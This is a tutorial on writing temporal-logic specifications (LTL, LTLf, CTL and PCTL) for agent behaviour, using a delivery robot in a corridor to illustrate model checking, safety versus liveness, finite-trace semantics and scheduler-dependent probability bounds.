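# Writing correct temporal and probabilistic logic specifications for agent behavior

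## What it means to specify an agent's behavior in logic

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about change over time, such as that a certain failure never occurs or that every request eventually gets an answer. Computer scientists began using them in the late 1970s to state what programs must do, and roboticists now use them for robots. Probabilistic temporal logics can also express limits on how likely a failure may be. A requirement written in such a language is a formal *specification*. Its mathematical meaning is exact, so a computer can check whether a system meets it, given an equally exact description of the system. People write both the description and the requirement, and either can be wrong.

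### States, traces and chance

Suppose a delivery robot is at the door of a corridor, and a person may be inside. At each step the robot can go or wait. To describe this scene to a machine, we start with its *states*, the distinct situations the robot and its surroundings can be in. Each state has labels for what is true in it. Such a label is called an *atomic proposition*, a basic statement that is true or false in each state. We can use four for the robot: *person* (someone is in the corridor), *going* (the robot is moving through it), *delivered* and *collided*. A specification can mention only what has a label, so with these four we can't require the robot to keep its distance or to avoid frightening people.

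| State | True propositions | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| At the door, corridor clear | none | If the robot waits: clear (0.8) or occupied (0.2). If it goes: moving, corridor clear |
| At the door, corridor occupied | *person* | If the robot waits: clear (0.8) or occupied (0.2). If it goes: moving, corridor occupied |
| Moving, corridor clear | *going* | Delivered |
| Moving, corridor occupied | *going*, *person* | Delivered (0.9) or collided (0.1) |
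| Delivered | *delivered* | No further change |
| Collided | *collided*, *person* | No further change |

The probabilities are illustrative, and the model is crude. For example, nobody in the model steps into the corridor after the robot has set off, though someone could in a real corridor.

One run of the robot passes through a sequence of states, called its *trace*. A run might start at the door with the corridor occupied, continue at the door with the corridor clear, then pass to moving and finally to delivered, where it stays forever. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite, and by convention a finished run repeats its final state. This convention comes from work on programs that aren't meant to end. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) criticized earlier theories of correctness for covering only programs with a beginning, an end and an output. An operating system has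 no proper end, and if it halts, something has usually gone wrong. Pnueli designed his framework for anything that moves from state to state in discrete steps, and he named robot-driving programs as one case.

Once a rule fixes what the robot does in every state, the model is a *Markov chain*, in which each state determines the probabilities of the next state. The probability of a finite stretch of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Many events can happen in infinitely many ways, and the probability of such an event is the sum of these products. The summer-school slides for PRISM (2010), a program for analyzing such models, give the example of a device that tries to send a message. At each attempt it succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and otherwise tries again at the next step. It can succeed without any failure at the first attempt, the second,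 the third and so on, so the probability that it does is 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.01² × 0.98 + … = 98/99.

A Markov chain cannot represent a choice that has not yet been made, such as the one the robot faces at the door. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, includes such choices. In each state, something picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The choice need not be the agent's. In the tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker also use MDPs to model an environment whose statistics are unknown and the unpredictable order in which components running in parallel take their turns.

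In an MDP, the probability of a collision depends on which choices are made. A *scheduler* is a rule that makes all of these choices, using the whole run so far if necessary. In reinforcement learning, it is usually called a *policy*. Suppose the robot starts at the door with a person in the corridor. If it goes at once, it collides with probability 0.1. If it waits one step and then goes whether or not the corridor is clear, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. It never collides if it waits until the corridor is clear or if it waits forever.

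Each of these rules turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The rule "wait one step, then go" needs memory, because the robot may be at the same occupied door twice and act differently the second time. For a rule with memory, the states of the resulting chain are the histories of the run, as Kwiatkowska and Parker explain.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

A *model checker* is a program that decides whether a given model satisfies a given formula. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's published Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), lists three components: a language for specifications, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the state space exhaustively. Because the search is exhaustive, the verdict covers every trace the model allows, whereas testing the robot a thousand times covers only the traces from those runs.

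For a model without probabilities, a checker returns yes or no. If the formula fails, most checkers also return a *counterexample*, a trace that shows how it fails. Early tools lacked this feature, which Michael Browne added to a checker named MCB in 1984. In his part of the lecture, Clarke says that the importance of counterexamples is almost impossible to overstate and that some people use model checking only to get them.

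Probabilistic model checkers can answer yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the probability of a collision at most 0.05?", and numerical ones, such as "What is the probability of a collision?" For the policy "wait one step, then go", the answers are yes and 0.02. If the user asks the first question about the whole MDP, the tool has to check every scheduler, and the answer becomes no, because a robot that goes immediately collides with probability 0.1. The user therefore needs to know whether the question is about one policy or everything the robot could do.

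A check may also end without an answer. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists running out of computing resources as a regular outcome alongside "holds" and "violated". The cause is usually the number of states. If one component has *m* states, *n* of them running side by side can have *m* to the power *n*. The corridor robot has six states, so ten such robots could have some 60 million. Clarke and his co-authors call this state explosion the major problem of the field.

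### Two questions, of which the tool answers one

A model checker tests whether a system satisfies a formula. Engineers call this *verification*. Checking whether the formula expresses what its author wanted is a separate task, called *validation*. The two are easy to confuse because a positive result from the model checker appears to settle both.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state of a trace. Consider the requirement "The robot must not go while a person is in the corridor." Because the sentence contains no word such as "always", an author with the four propositions at hand might write only that *person* and *going* are not both true. The robot begins every run at the door, where *going* is false, so this formula is true of every trace, whatever the robot does next. Given this formula and the policy of going at once, the checker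 will correctly return yes, even though the robot runs into the person one time in ten.

Suppose the author notices and instead writes that *person* and *going* are not both true in *any* state. Now the checker rejects the policy of going at once, with a two-state counterexample in which the robot stands at the occupied door and then moves through the occupied corridor. The policy of waiting for a clear corridor passes, but so does the policy of waiting forever, under which the parcel never arrives. Whether that is a fault in the specification depends on what the author intended, and neither the model nor the formula contains that information. Checking also won't reveal that the author needs to decide whether the robot should stop halfway if somebody walks in after it, because the model has no such event.

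A wrong formula is more likely to be discovered when the checker reports a violation. The author then receives a trace, which may show that the behavior was acceptable and the formula was at fault. A passing check usually gives the author nothing to inspect. Overly strict specifications therefore tend to be noticed, while overly weak ones can go unnoticed through many successful checks. For requirements about harm, the overly weak specification is the more dangerous error, because it can permit the behavior it was meant to rule out.

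Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people understand LTL, warn that if a user misunderstands a property, "the tool will blindly apply this property", whether or not it was the one the user wanted. Their project began at a research talk about robot planning, where the speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Two members of the group noticed it, but the speaker and the rest of the audience did not, even though the audience had some knowledge of LTL. The incident led the group to survey students and researchers to find out how common such mistakes are.

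### Safety and liveness

The robot that waits forever satisfies a safety requirement but fails a liveness requirement. Lamport (1977) gave the two kinds of property these names in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, taking the terms from the theory of Petri nets, where they mean something different. Informally, a safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions that don't refer to good or bad.

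They define a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. In a safety property, every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. "*Person* and *going* are never both true" is a safety property because once the robot moves through an occupied corridor, nothing that happens later can make the trace satisfy it. In a liveness property, every finite prefix can be continued into a satisfying trace. "The robot eventually delivers" is a liveness property because even after a thousand steps of waiting, the delivery may come at the next step. It is still a liveness property even though the model above allows no delivery after a collision, because the definition covers every sequence of states that one could write down, including those the system cannot produce.

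An observer watching a running robot can report a safety violation at the step where it happens, provided the relevant propositions are visible, but no one can prove from a finite log that a liveness property has failed. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot delivers within twenty steps," makes the requirement a safety property, because an observer can tell at step twenty whether it has failed. An author who wants observers to be able to detect violations will therefore generally prefer a deadline.

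The terms "safety" and "liveness" mislead readers who expect their everyday meanings. Alpern and Schneider classify a server's handling requests in order of arrival as a safety property, even though violating it need not endanger anyone. Conversely, "after a collision the robot eventually calls for help" concerns a person's safety but is a liveness property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give "until" as an example of a mixture. On their reading, "The robot stays at the door until the corridor is clear" requires that the robot not leave before the corridor is clear, which is safety, and that the corridor eventually become clear, which is liveness. The robot cannot control the second part, so if a person stands in the corridor forever, the robot violates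 the requirement even if it waits at the door. Whoever wrote the requirement probably did not intend that.

### A short history

In 1977 Pnueli proposed reasoning about programs in a temporal logic, and linear temporal logic (LTL) descends from that proposal. Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, introduced computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe the tree of possible continuations from a state, whereas LTL formulas describe a single trace. Model checking dates from the same period. Clarke and Emerson proposed it in the United States and Queille and Sifakis independently in France, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for it. Algorithms for probabilistic systems followed during the 1980s, at first only for checking whether something happens with probability 0 or 1. In 1994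 Hansson and Jonsson published the logic now known as probabilistic CTL (PCTL), which can express requirements such as a service responding within two seconds with a probability of at least 98 percent. Kwiatkowska and Parker date the first industrial-strength probabilistic checkers to the 2000s and call PRISM the leading one, though they develop PRISM themselves, so that judgment calls for some caution. Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *A Storm is Coming*, introduced Storm, a competing checker from Aachen. Storm accepts models in PRISM's language, so a user can run the same description of a robot through both programs and compare the answers.

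## Linear and branching time: what LTL and CTL formulas say

LTL describes single traces, while CTL describes the tree of possible continuations. Many requirements have a version in each logic, and the two versions often agree, so people writing specifications can use the logics interchangeably for a long time before they meet a requirement for which the choice matters.

### The operators of LTL

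LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators that refer to later positions in the trace. If we number the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, the operators have these definitions:

- X φ ("next") is true at position *i* if φ is true at position *i* + 1.
- F φ ("finally", or "eventually") is true at *i* if φ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*.
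- G φ ("globally", or "always") is true at *i* if φ is true at every position *j* ≥ *i*.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every position from *i* up to, but not including, *j*.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true at *i* if φ U ψ is true there or G φ is true there.

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at position 0. F and G include the present position, whereas the English words "eventually" and "from now on" may or may not include it. X and U are the only temporal operators needed, since F φ is short for *true* U φ and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

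In one run, the delivery robot starts at the door with a person in the corridor (position 0), waits one step until the corridor is clear (position 1), moves through it (position 2) and delivers (position 3). From position 3 onward, the trace repeats the delivered state forever.

| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X *person* | false | The corridor is clear at position 1 |
| F *delivered* | true | The robot has delivered at position 3 |
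| G ¬*going* | false | The robot is moving at position 2 |
| ¬*going* U ¬*person* | true | The corridor is clear at position 1, and the robot is still at position 0 |
| ¬*collided* U (*person* ∧ *going*) | false | The robot never moves through an occupied corridor |
| ¬*collided* W (*person* ∧ *going*) | true | There is no such move, but no collision either |

Someone might write either of the last two formulas to express "no collision happens before the robot enters an occupied corridor." The formula with the ordinary until also requires the robot to enter an occupied corridor at some point, which the writer wanted to avoid.

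A model satisfies an LTL formula if every trace from its initial state satisfies it. A model can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. The corridor robot may deliver, but it may also wait forever, so neither F *delivered* nor ¬F *delivered* holds of the model. When a checker reports that a formula fails, at least one trace violates it, but the other traces may all satisfy it.

### Small changes that alter the requirement

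Suppose the robot's states also carry a label *request*, true when somebody is asking for a parcel. The formula *request* → F *delivered* applies only to a request at position 0, so it doesn't require the robot to serve later requests. If there is no request at position 0, the formula is vacuously true whatever happens later. G(*request* → F *delivered*) applies the condition at every position. For example, a trace with no request at position 0, a request at position 1 and no deliveries satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

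Even the version with G may be weaker than its author thinks. It sets no limit on the delay, and one delivery can satisfy any number of earlier requests. In the corridor model it is weaker still, because *delivered* stays true forever after the first delivery and F includes the present, so every later request would count as satisfied as soon as it is made. A label that is true only at the step of a handover would fix this.

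The order of F and G changes a formula's meaning. GF *p* means that *p* is true infinitely often, so from every position, *p* holds either there or at a later position. FG *p* means that from some position on, *p* is always true. For a robot with a label *charging*, GF *charging* is true if the robot keeps returning to its charger, while FG *charging* is true if it eventually docks and never leaves. FG *p* implies GF *p*, but not the reverse. If the corridor alternates forever between occupied and clear, GF *person* is true and FG *person* is false. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh show that longer chains of F and G add no new meanings, since GFG *p* is equivalent to FG *p*, and FGF *p* to GF *p*.

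If a trace ends by repeating one state forever, GF *p* and FG *p* are both true exactly when *p* is true in that state. All the robot's completed deliveries end this way, so testing a formula on them won't show that its author has swapped GF and FG. The author also needs at least one trace that loops through two different states.

The requirement to stay at the door until the corridor is clear can be written as ¬*going* U ¬*person*, but this formula also requires that the person eventually leave. Replacing U with W removes that requirement. Since φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ, an author can write the weak version and then decide separately whether anyone should have to guarantee F ψ.

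Neither version of until constrains a run after the first position where ψ is true. Suppose the corridor is occupied, then clear, then occupied again, and the robot sets off only then and meets the person. Both ¬*going* U ¬*person* and its weak version are true of this run, because the corridor was clear at position 1 and the robot had not moved before then. A formula that forbids the encounter at any time needs G, as in G ¬(*person* ∧ *going*). Until also doesn't require φ to become false when ψ becomes true, so the robot may keep standing at the door after the corridor has cleared.

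### When the trace ends

Many traces are finite, such as those from reinforcement learning episodes or log files. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL but interprets them over positions 0 to *last*. G φ then means that φ holds at every position up to and including the last, and F φ means that φ holds at one or more of those positions. If an episode ends while a robot is still waiting to deliver, its trace violates F *delivered*. The trace satisfies G ¬*collided* if the robot has not collided by the end of the episode, even if it would have crashed one step later.

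A deadline can be simple to specify over finite traces. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a philosopher with a bowl of ice cream who, if she wants to eat, must do so before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(*wants* → F *eats*) is enough. Over infinite traces, the specification needs another proposition, *melted*, and a formula with four parts: the ice cream isn't melted at first, it eventually melts, it then stays melted, and whenever she wants to eat before it melts, she eats while it is still unmelted.

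The last position of a finite trace has no successor, so the semantics must define what the next operator means there. De Giacomo and Vardi use a *strong next*, in which X φ is true exactly when a next position exists and φ is true there. At the last position, X φ is therefore false for every φ, even *true*. The *weak next* requires φ at the next position only if there is one, so it is always true at the last position. Over infinite traces the two operators are equivalent, and ¬X φ means the same as X ¬φ. Over finite traces, ¬X φ and X ¬φ are not equivalent, because at the last position the first is true and the second is false.

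The rule G(*person* → X ¬*going*) requires that whenever a person is in the corridor, the robot is not moving at the next step. Under the strong reading of X, an episode that ends with a person in the corridor violates the rule, even if the robot never moved, so the rule's author almost certainly wants the weak next. If the rule instead requires an action at the next step, such as sounding a horn, the strong next may be right, because an episode that ends too early leaves the action undone.

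Tools differ on whether plain X means the weak or the strong next. In Spot, a widely used library for LTL and automata, X over finite traces is the weak next, and the strong next has its own operator. In *Issue in translation from LTLf*, a message to Spot's mailing list, Faella suspected a bug because Spot's translation of X disagreed with a published one. The reply explained that the publication used the strong next. Anyone who copies an LTLf formula from a paper into a tool should first check which meaning each gives X, because the formula is legal syntax under both and a mismatch produces no error message.

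GF and FG change more drastically. On a finite trace, GF φ and FG φ both reduce to "φ is true at the last position". GF φ requires φ to hold at or after every position, and the last position has no later one, so φ must hold there. In LTLf, a robot can therefore satisfy GF *charging*, the requirement to keep returning to the charger, by visiting the charger once, at the final step. The formula does not reduce this way when F φ is required only under a condition, so G(*request* → F *delivered*) still requires a delivery at or after each request.

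Some sensible tasks become impossible over finite traces. For example, a robot may be required to visit the kitchen, to go to the ward after every visit to the kitchen and to the kitchen after every visit to the ward, and never to be in both at once. It can do this over an infinite trace by alternating between them forever, but no finite trace satisfies the requirement, because the last visit is not followed by the visit it requires. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, use a formula of this form to show how far the finite and infinite interpretations can differ.

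They mainly asked when the difference does no harm. Researchers in planning and business-process modeling had long used tools for infinite traces on processes that end. One common method pads the trace after its last real state with an endless series of states in which a new proposition, *end*, is true and all others are false. De Giacomo and his co-authors call an LTLf formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite trace, the formula is true of that trace exactly when the same formula, read as ordinary LTL, is true of the padded trace.

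They also give a mechanical test for insensitivity. Any LTLf formula can be translated into an LTL formula that spells out its finite meaning on padded traces. For example, F φ becomes F(φ ∧ ¬*end*), and G φ becomes G(φ ∨ *end*). A formula is insensitive exactly when it agrees with its translation on every padded trace, which an ordinary LTL tool can check. Using the model checker NuSMV, they found that 17 of the 18 standard constraints of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, are insensitive.

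The exception is a constraint that tasks *a* and *b* must not occur next to each other. Its formula uses the strong next to require that the step after *a* is not *b*, so it also forbids *a* as the final task, which the informal descriptions of DECLARE don't mention. Padding hides the problem by supplying a next step. De Giacomo and his co-authors repair the formula with the weak next. But even these specialists, writing about this kind of error, printed a formula with another flaw. It joins its two halves with "if and only if" where the English description needs "if … then", so taken literally, it also requires *b* after every step without *a*.

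Insensitivity can depend on the choice of labels. G *a* is sensitive because padding makes *a* false after the end of the trace. If "the battery is always sufficient" is written as G *battery_ok*, it therefore fails on every padded trace, while G ¬*battery_low* is unaffected. Another way of padding is to repeat the final state forever, which De Giacomo and his co-authors consider better suited to propositions that describe states than to ones that name actions. Every formula without a next operator, including both battery formulas, keeps its value under this padding, because F, G and U give the same result on the repeated states as on the last state alone. Only formulas with X then need to be checked.

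A formula can be insensitive to infiniteness and still be useless on finite traces. The shuttle formula is an example, since it is false of every finite trace and every padded one. A follow-up, *Do You Need Infinite Time* (2019), therefore also examines when a formula that is true of some infinite trace is true of some finite trace.

All this assumes that the run is over. A log copied mid-run can't show that F *delivered* has failed. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) rejects LTLf for this reason and adopts a weak reading, in which a finite trace is good if it is a prefix of a trace that satisfies F *p*. So an author has to find out what the end of a trace represents before choosing an interpretation.

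### How a checker searches for a violation

A checker decides whether every trace of a model satisfies φ by looking for a trace that satisfies ¬φ. Negating the formula only adds one symbol, and it avoids having to construct an automaton that accepts everything another automaton rejects, which can take a great deal of computation.

The checker turns ¬φ into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that reads an infinite trace one state at a time. Some of the automaton's own states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a trace if it can read the trace while passing through an accepting state infinitely often.

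The formula G(*going* → F *delivered*) requires that whenever the robot sets off, it eventually delivers. Its negation, F(*going* ∧ G ¬*delivered*), means that at some point the robot is moving and from then on it never delivers. An automaton with two states can recognize this negation. In *q*₀, it can read any robot state and stay in *q*₀. When it reads a robot state in which *going* is true and *delivered* is false, it may instead move to *q*₁. In *q*₁, the accepting state, it can read only robot states in which *delivered* is false, and it stays there.

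Next the checker combines the automaton with the model. Each state of the combination pairs a robot state with an automaton state, and a step is possible only if both can take it. The model places no further condition on a trace. Huuck's *Temporal Logic* likens it to a Büchi automaton in which every state is accepting. A violation is a path in the combination that reaches an accepting pair and can return to it infinitely often.

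The search finds a violation for the corridor robot. The robot stands at the occupied door while the automaton is in *q*₀. It moves into the occupied corridor, and the automaton reads that state and goes to *q*₁. The robot then collides, after which its state repeats forever and the automaton stays in *q*₁. If the robot delivers instead, the automaton can't read the delivered state from *q*₁, so that path yields no violation. The counterexample is a *lasso*, a finite stem that leads into a loop. Because the combination has finitely many pairs, if there is any violation, there is one of this shape, so if the search finds none, the formula holds.

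A finite prefix of the lasso is enough to prove that a safety property is violated, but proving a liveness violation requires the loop. If F *delivered* fails, for example, the checker can return a one-state loop in which the robot waits forever at the occupied door.

The translation into an automaton splits a formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on. For until, φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). Either ψ holds now and the formula is satisfied, or φ holds now and φ U ψ remains as an obligation at the next position. Each state of the automaton is a set of such obligations. The acceptance condition rules out runs that satisfy φ at each step but postpone ψ forever. Since the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the formula, long formulas can take a lot of computation to check. Slides from the University of Toronto give the time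 for this kind of check as linear in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the specification.

For finite traces, an ordinary finite automaton is enough. It accepts a trace if no obligation is left at the last position. De Giacomo and colleagues give a direct construction, partly because earlier work in planning had built the Büchi automaton for a formula and then treated its accepting states as final states. For the shuttle task, this earlier method produces an automaton that accepts some finite traces, even though none satisfies the formula. Searching only for a finite trace, and not for a loop, can also be faster. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) reports that its prototype, which searches this way, outperformed tools that reduced the problem to standard LTL.

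### CTL and its path quantifiers

Each position in a trace has one future, but a state of a model may have several, depending on what the robot and the person do next. CTL formulas describe these futures with two *path quantifiers*, A ("on all paths from this state") and E ("on some path from this state"). A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the model's transitions.

In CTL, a path quantifier comes directly before each temporal operator, giving pairs such as AX, EX, AF, EF, AG and EG. Until has the forms A(φ U ψ) and E(φ U ψ). Katoen (2019), in *Computation Tree Logic*, gives four of the pairs descriptive names: EF φ is "potentially φ", AF φ is "inevitably φ", EG φ is "potentially always φ" and AG φ is "invariantly φ".

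When the corridor robot is at the occupied door, EF *delivered* is true because some path leads to a delivery. AF *delivered* is false because the robot may wait forever, and the path where it does so makes EG ¬*going* true. AG ¬*collided* is false because a collision is possible.

The pairs can be nested, with the inner pair evaluated from each state that the outer one reaches. AG EF *delivered* means that from every reachable state, a delivery is still possible. The corridor model fails this because no delivery is possible after a collision. If the robot can no longer enter an occupied corridor, AG EF *delivered* becomes true, since the robot can always wait for the person to leave and then go. AF *delivered* is still false, since the robot can also wait forever.

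A CTL checker computes the set of states in which each part of a formula is true, starting with the innermost part. For EF *delivered*, it starts with the delivered state, adds every state that can reach the set in one step, and repeats this until nothing changes. Its running time is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Since a CTL formula is either true or false in each state, a model with one initial state always satisfies either the formula or its negation. In LTL, such a model can satisfy neither. Katoen warns that a model with several initial states can also satisfy neither in CTL, since the formula may be true in one initial state and false in another.

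### Where the two logics part

Putting an A before every temporal operator in an LTL formula produces a CTL formula that is only sometimes equivalent to the original. G(*request* → F *delivered*) and AG(*request* → AF *delivered*) hold in exactly the same models, but FG *p* and AF AG *p* differ on some models, including one with only three states.

| State | *p* | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ (initial) | true | *s*₀ or *s*₁ |
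| *s*₁ | false | *s*₂ |
| *s*₂ | true | *s*₂ |

Every path either stays in *s*₀ forever or eventually moves to *s*₁ and then to *s*₂, where it stays. In the first case *p* is always true, and in the second it is false exactly once, in *s*₁, and true from then on. So FG *p* is true of every path.

AF AG *p* requires every path to reach a state in which AG *p* is true, meaning that *p* holds in that state and in every state reachable from it. AG *p* is true in *s*₂. It is false in *s*₁, because *p* is false there, and in *s*₀, because the run could still move to *s*₁. The path that stays in *s*₀ forever therefore never reaches a state in which AG *p* is true, so the formula fails, even though *p* is true at every position on that path.

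Let *p* mean that a robot is parked. In *s*₀ it is parked at its base but free to leave once, in *s*₁ it is driving, and in *s*₂ it is parked for good. On every run the robot is eventually parked forever, so FG *p* holds. AF AG *p* requires every run to reach a state from which the robot can no longer drive off. It fails because a run that stays in *s*₀ forever never reaches such a state. "The robot eventually stays parked" could mean either formula.

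Katoen outlines a proof that no other CTL formula expresses FG *p* either. For every length *n*, there are two models that no CTL formula of length up to *n* can distinguish, although FG *p* holds in only one of them. For the opposite direction, he cites a theorem of Clarke and Draghicescu. If a CTL formula has any LTL equivalent, then deleting all its path quantifiers produces one. Deleting them from AF AG *p* leaves FG *p*, but the two formulas differ on the three-state model above, so AF AG *p* has no LTL equivalent.

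The CTL formula AG EF *reset* has no LTL equivalent. It means that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a reset, and it is a natural way to require that a system never enter a state it can't recover from. Deleting the path quantifiers leaves GF *reset*, which requires resets to occur infinitely often. In a two-state model from TU Graz slides (2024), a run can always move to the state where *p* holds but can also loop forever in the other state, so AG EF *p* is true and GF *p* is false.

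Katoen also gives a direct proof. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF *reset*. Take a model with a working state *s* and a reset state *t*, in which the system can stay in *s* or move to *t*, and can return from *t* to *s*. This model satisfies AG EF *reset*, so all its traces must satisfy φ, including the one that stays in *s* forever. If we delete *t*, that trace is the only one left, so the smaller model also satisfies φ. But a reset is no longer possible in the smaller model, so it doesn't satisfy AG EF *reset*, and the two formulas can't be equivalent. The limitation exists because a trace shows only what happened, not what else could have happened. De Giacomo and Vardi run into the same limit when they encode planning problems. A linear-time formula can state that an action occurs only if its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever the precondition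 holds.

The logic CTL* allows path quantifiers and temporal operators in any arrangement and contains both LTL and CTL. An LTL formula φ becomes A φ in CTL*, so FG *p* becomes A FG *p*, with one quantifier for both operators. A single CTL* formula can also combine a requirement that only LTL can express with one that only CTL can express. If both requirements simply have to hold, checking each one separately is enough.

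### Choosing a logic for a requirement

| Requirement for the robot | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| It never moves through an occupied corridor | G ¬(*person* ∧ *going*), or the same with AG | LTL or CTL |
| Every request leads to a delivery | G(*request* → F *delivered*), or AG(*request* → AF *delivered*) | LTL or CTL |
| On every run, it eventually parks for good | FG *parked* | LTL |
| On every run, it reaches a point after which it can't leave | AF AG *parked* | CTL |
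| A reset is possible from every situation | AG EF *reset* | CTL |
| If the corridor is clear again and again, it delivers | (GF ¬*person*) → F *delivered* | LTL |
| It delivers before the episode ends | F *delivered* | LTLf |

The wording of a requirement often determines which logic to use. "Can", "is able to" and "it remains possible" call for E, and so for CTL. "Will", "never" and "whenever" usually describe every run. LTL is generally more convenient for these, because an author can combine conditions about a whole run without deciding where each quantifier goes. For example, under the corridor requirement in the table, the robot must deliver, assuming that people don't block the way forever. CTL can't state such an assumption inside a formula, although many CTL checkers let the user supply it separately as a *fairness constraint*.

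The choice between LTL and CTL also depends on what is available to check the formula against. Someone with only logs of a deployed robot has single traces and can evaluate LTL or LTLf on them, subject to the reservations above about what the end of a log means. Checking AG EF *reset* requires a model of the robot, because no collection of logs can refute it. A reset may have been possible even if nobody performed it.

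If engineers block some of the robot's actions after the check, and the robot can still act in every state, its remaining traces are a subset of the old ones, so every LTL formula that held before still holds. But a CTL formula with E may no longer hold, because the blocked action could have been the only route to a reset. Such a formula needs to be checked again after every restriction, including those added for safety.

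Finally, E means only that a suitable path exists in the model, and that path may depend on the person in the corridor as much as on the robot. EF *delivered* is true at the occupied door even for a robot that never enters an occupied corridor, but only because the person might leave. EF does not express that the robot, or its operator, can bring something about whatever others do. An author who wants to specify that has to work out who makes each choice in the model.

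## Probability bounds and schedulers in PCTL

CTL can express that every path from the door leads to a delivery, or that some path does. It doesn't distinguish a path that the robot takes almost every time from one that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces the two path quantifiers with a bound on probability, so an author can require a delivery with probability at least 0.99.

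### PCTL on a Markov chain

A PCTL *state formula* is true or false in a state, and a *path formula* is true or false of a path. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, give a short grammar for both:

- A state formula is *true*, an atomic proposition, a combination of state formulas with ¬ and ∧, or P⋈p [ψ]. Here ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, *p* is a number from 0 to 1, and ψ is a path formula.
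- A path formula is X φ, φ₁ U φ₂ or φ₁ U≤k φ₂, where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are state formulas. The bounded until, U≤k, also requires φ₂ to become true within *k* steps.

In a Markov chain, P⋈p [ψ] is true in a state if the total probability of the paths from that state that satisfy ψ meets the bound. F φ is again short for *true* U φ. The grammar doesn't allow ¬ in front of a path formula, so G is defined using F and a changed probability bound. A path satisfies G φ exactly when it doesn't satisfy F ¬φ, so P≥0.99 [G ¬*collided*] is short for P≤0.01 [F *collided*].

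With bounds of 0 and 1, PCTL is close to CTL. P>0 [F φ] means the same as EF φ, but P≥1 [F φ] is weaker than AF φ. Suppose the robot from the first corridor model always waits for a clear corridor and then goes. AF *delivered* is false at the occupied door, because on one path the person stands there forever. P≥1 [F *delivered*] is true, because the person stays for *n* more steps with probability 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

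However, the probabilistic and all-paths versions of a prohibition, such as P≥1 [G ¬*collided*] and AG ¬*collided*, always agree. If a collision is possible, some finite path leads to it, and every finite path in a Markov chain has positive probability, so both formulas fail.

### When every scheduler must meet the bound

A state of a Markov chain has one probability for each path formula, so exactly one of P≥p [ψ] and P<p [ψ] is true there. In an MDP, the probability depends on the scheduler. Kwiatkowska and Parker define P⋈p [ψ] to be true in a state of an MDP if the bound holds under *every* scheduler.

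The checker can verify a probability bound for every scheduler without trying each one. A lower bound (≥ or >) holds for every scheduler if it holds for Pmin, the lowest probability under any scheduler. An upper bound (≤ or <) holds for every scheduler if it holds for Pmax, the highest.

A smaller model of the robot has one state for the door, with two actions. "Go" delivers the parcel with probability 0.99 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. "Wait" leaves the robot at the door. If the robot eventually goes, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.99, so Pmax of F *delivered* is 0.99. Pmin is 0 because the robot can wait forever and never deliver.

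| Formula at the door | Value that decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.99 [F *delivered*] | Pmin = 0 | false |
| P<0.99 [F *delivered*] | Pmax = 0.99 | false |
| P≤0.99 [F *delivered*] | Pmax = 0.99 | true |
| P≤0.01 [F *collided*] | Pmax = 0.01 | true |

The first two rows are consistent, though they look contradictory to anyone used to Markov chains. If P≥0.99 [F *delivered*] is false, at least one scheduler delivers with a probability below 0.99, whereas P<0.99 [F *delivered*] means that every scheduler does. An engineer who sees the first verdict and reports that the robot delivers less than 99 percent of the time has confused the negation of the first formula with the second formula. Asking the tool for both Pmin and Pmax avoids this mistake by showing how far the schedulers differ.

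Quantifying over all schedulers works well for prohibitions. P≤0.01 [F *collided*] covers any policy the robot might later run, including a learned one, provided the model is right. For delivery requirements, quantifying over all schedulers is often too strict, because it includes schedulers under which the robot does nothing and so never delivers.

### When one scheduler is enough

A designer who is still choosing a policy usually wants to know whether some scheduler delivers with probability at least 0.99. The PCTL formula ¬P<0.99 [F *delivered*] expresses this, and it is true at the door. It is easier to compute Pmax and compare it with 0.99. PRISM's *The P operator* notes that the tool can also output a scheduler that achieves the optimum.

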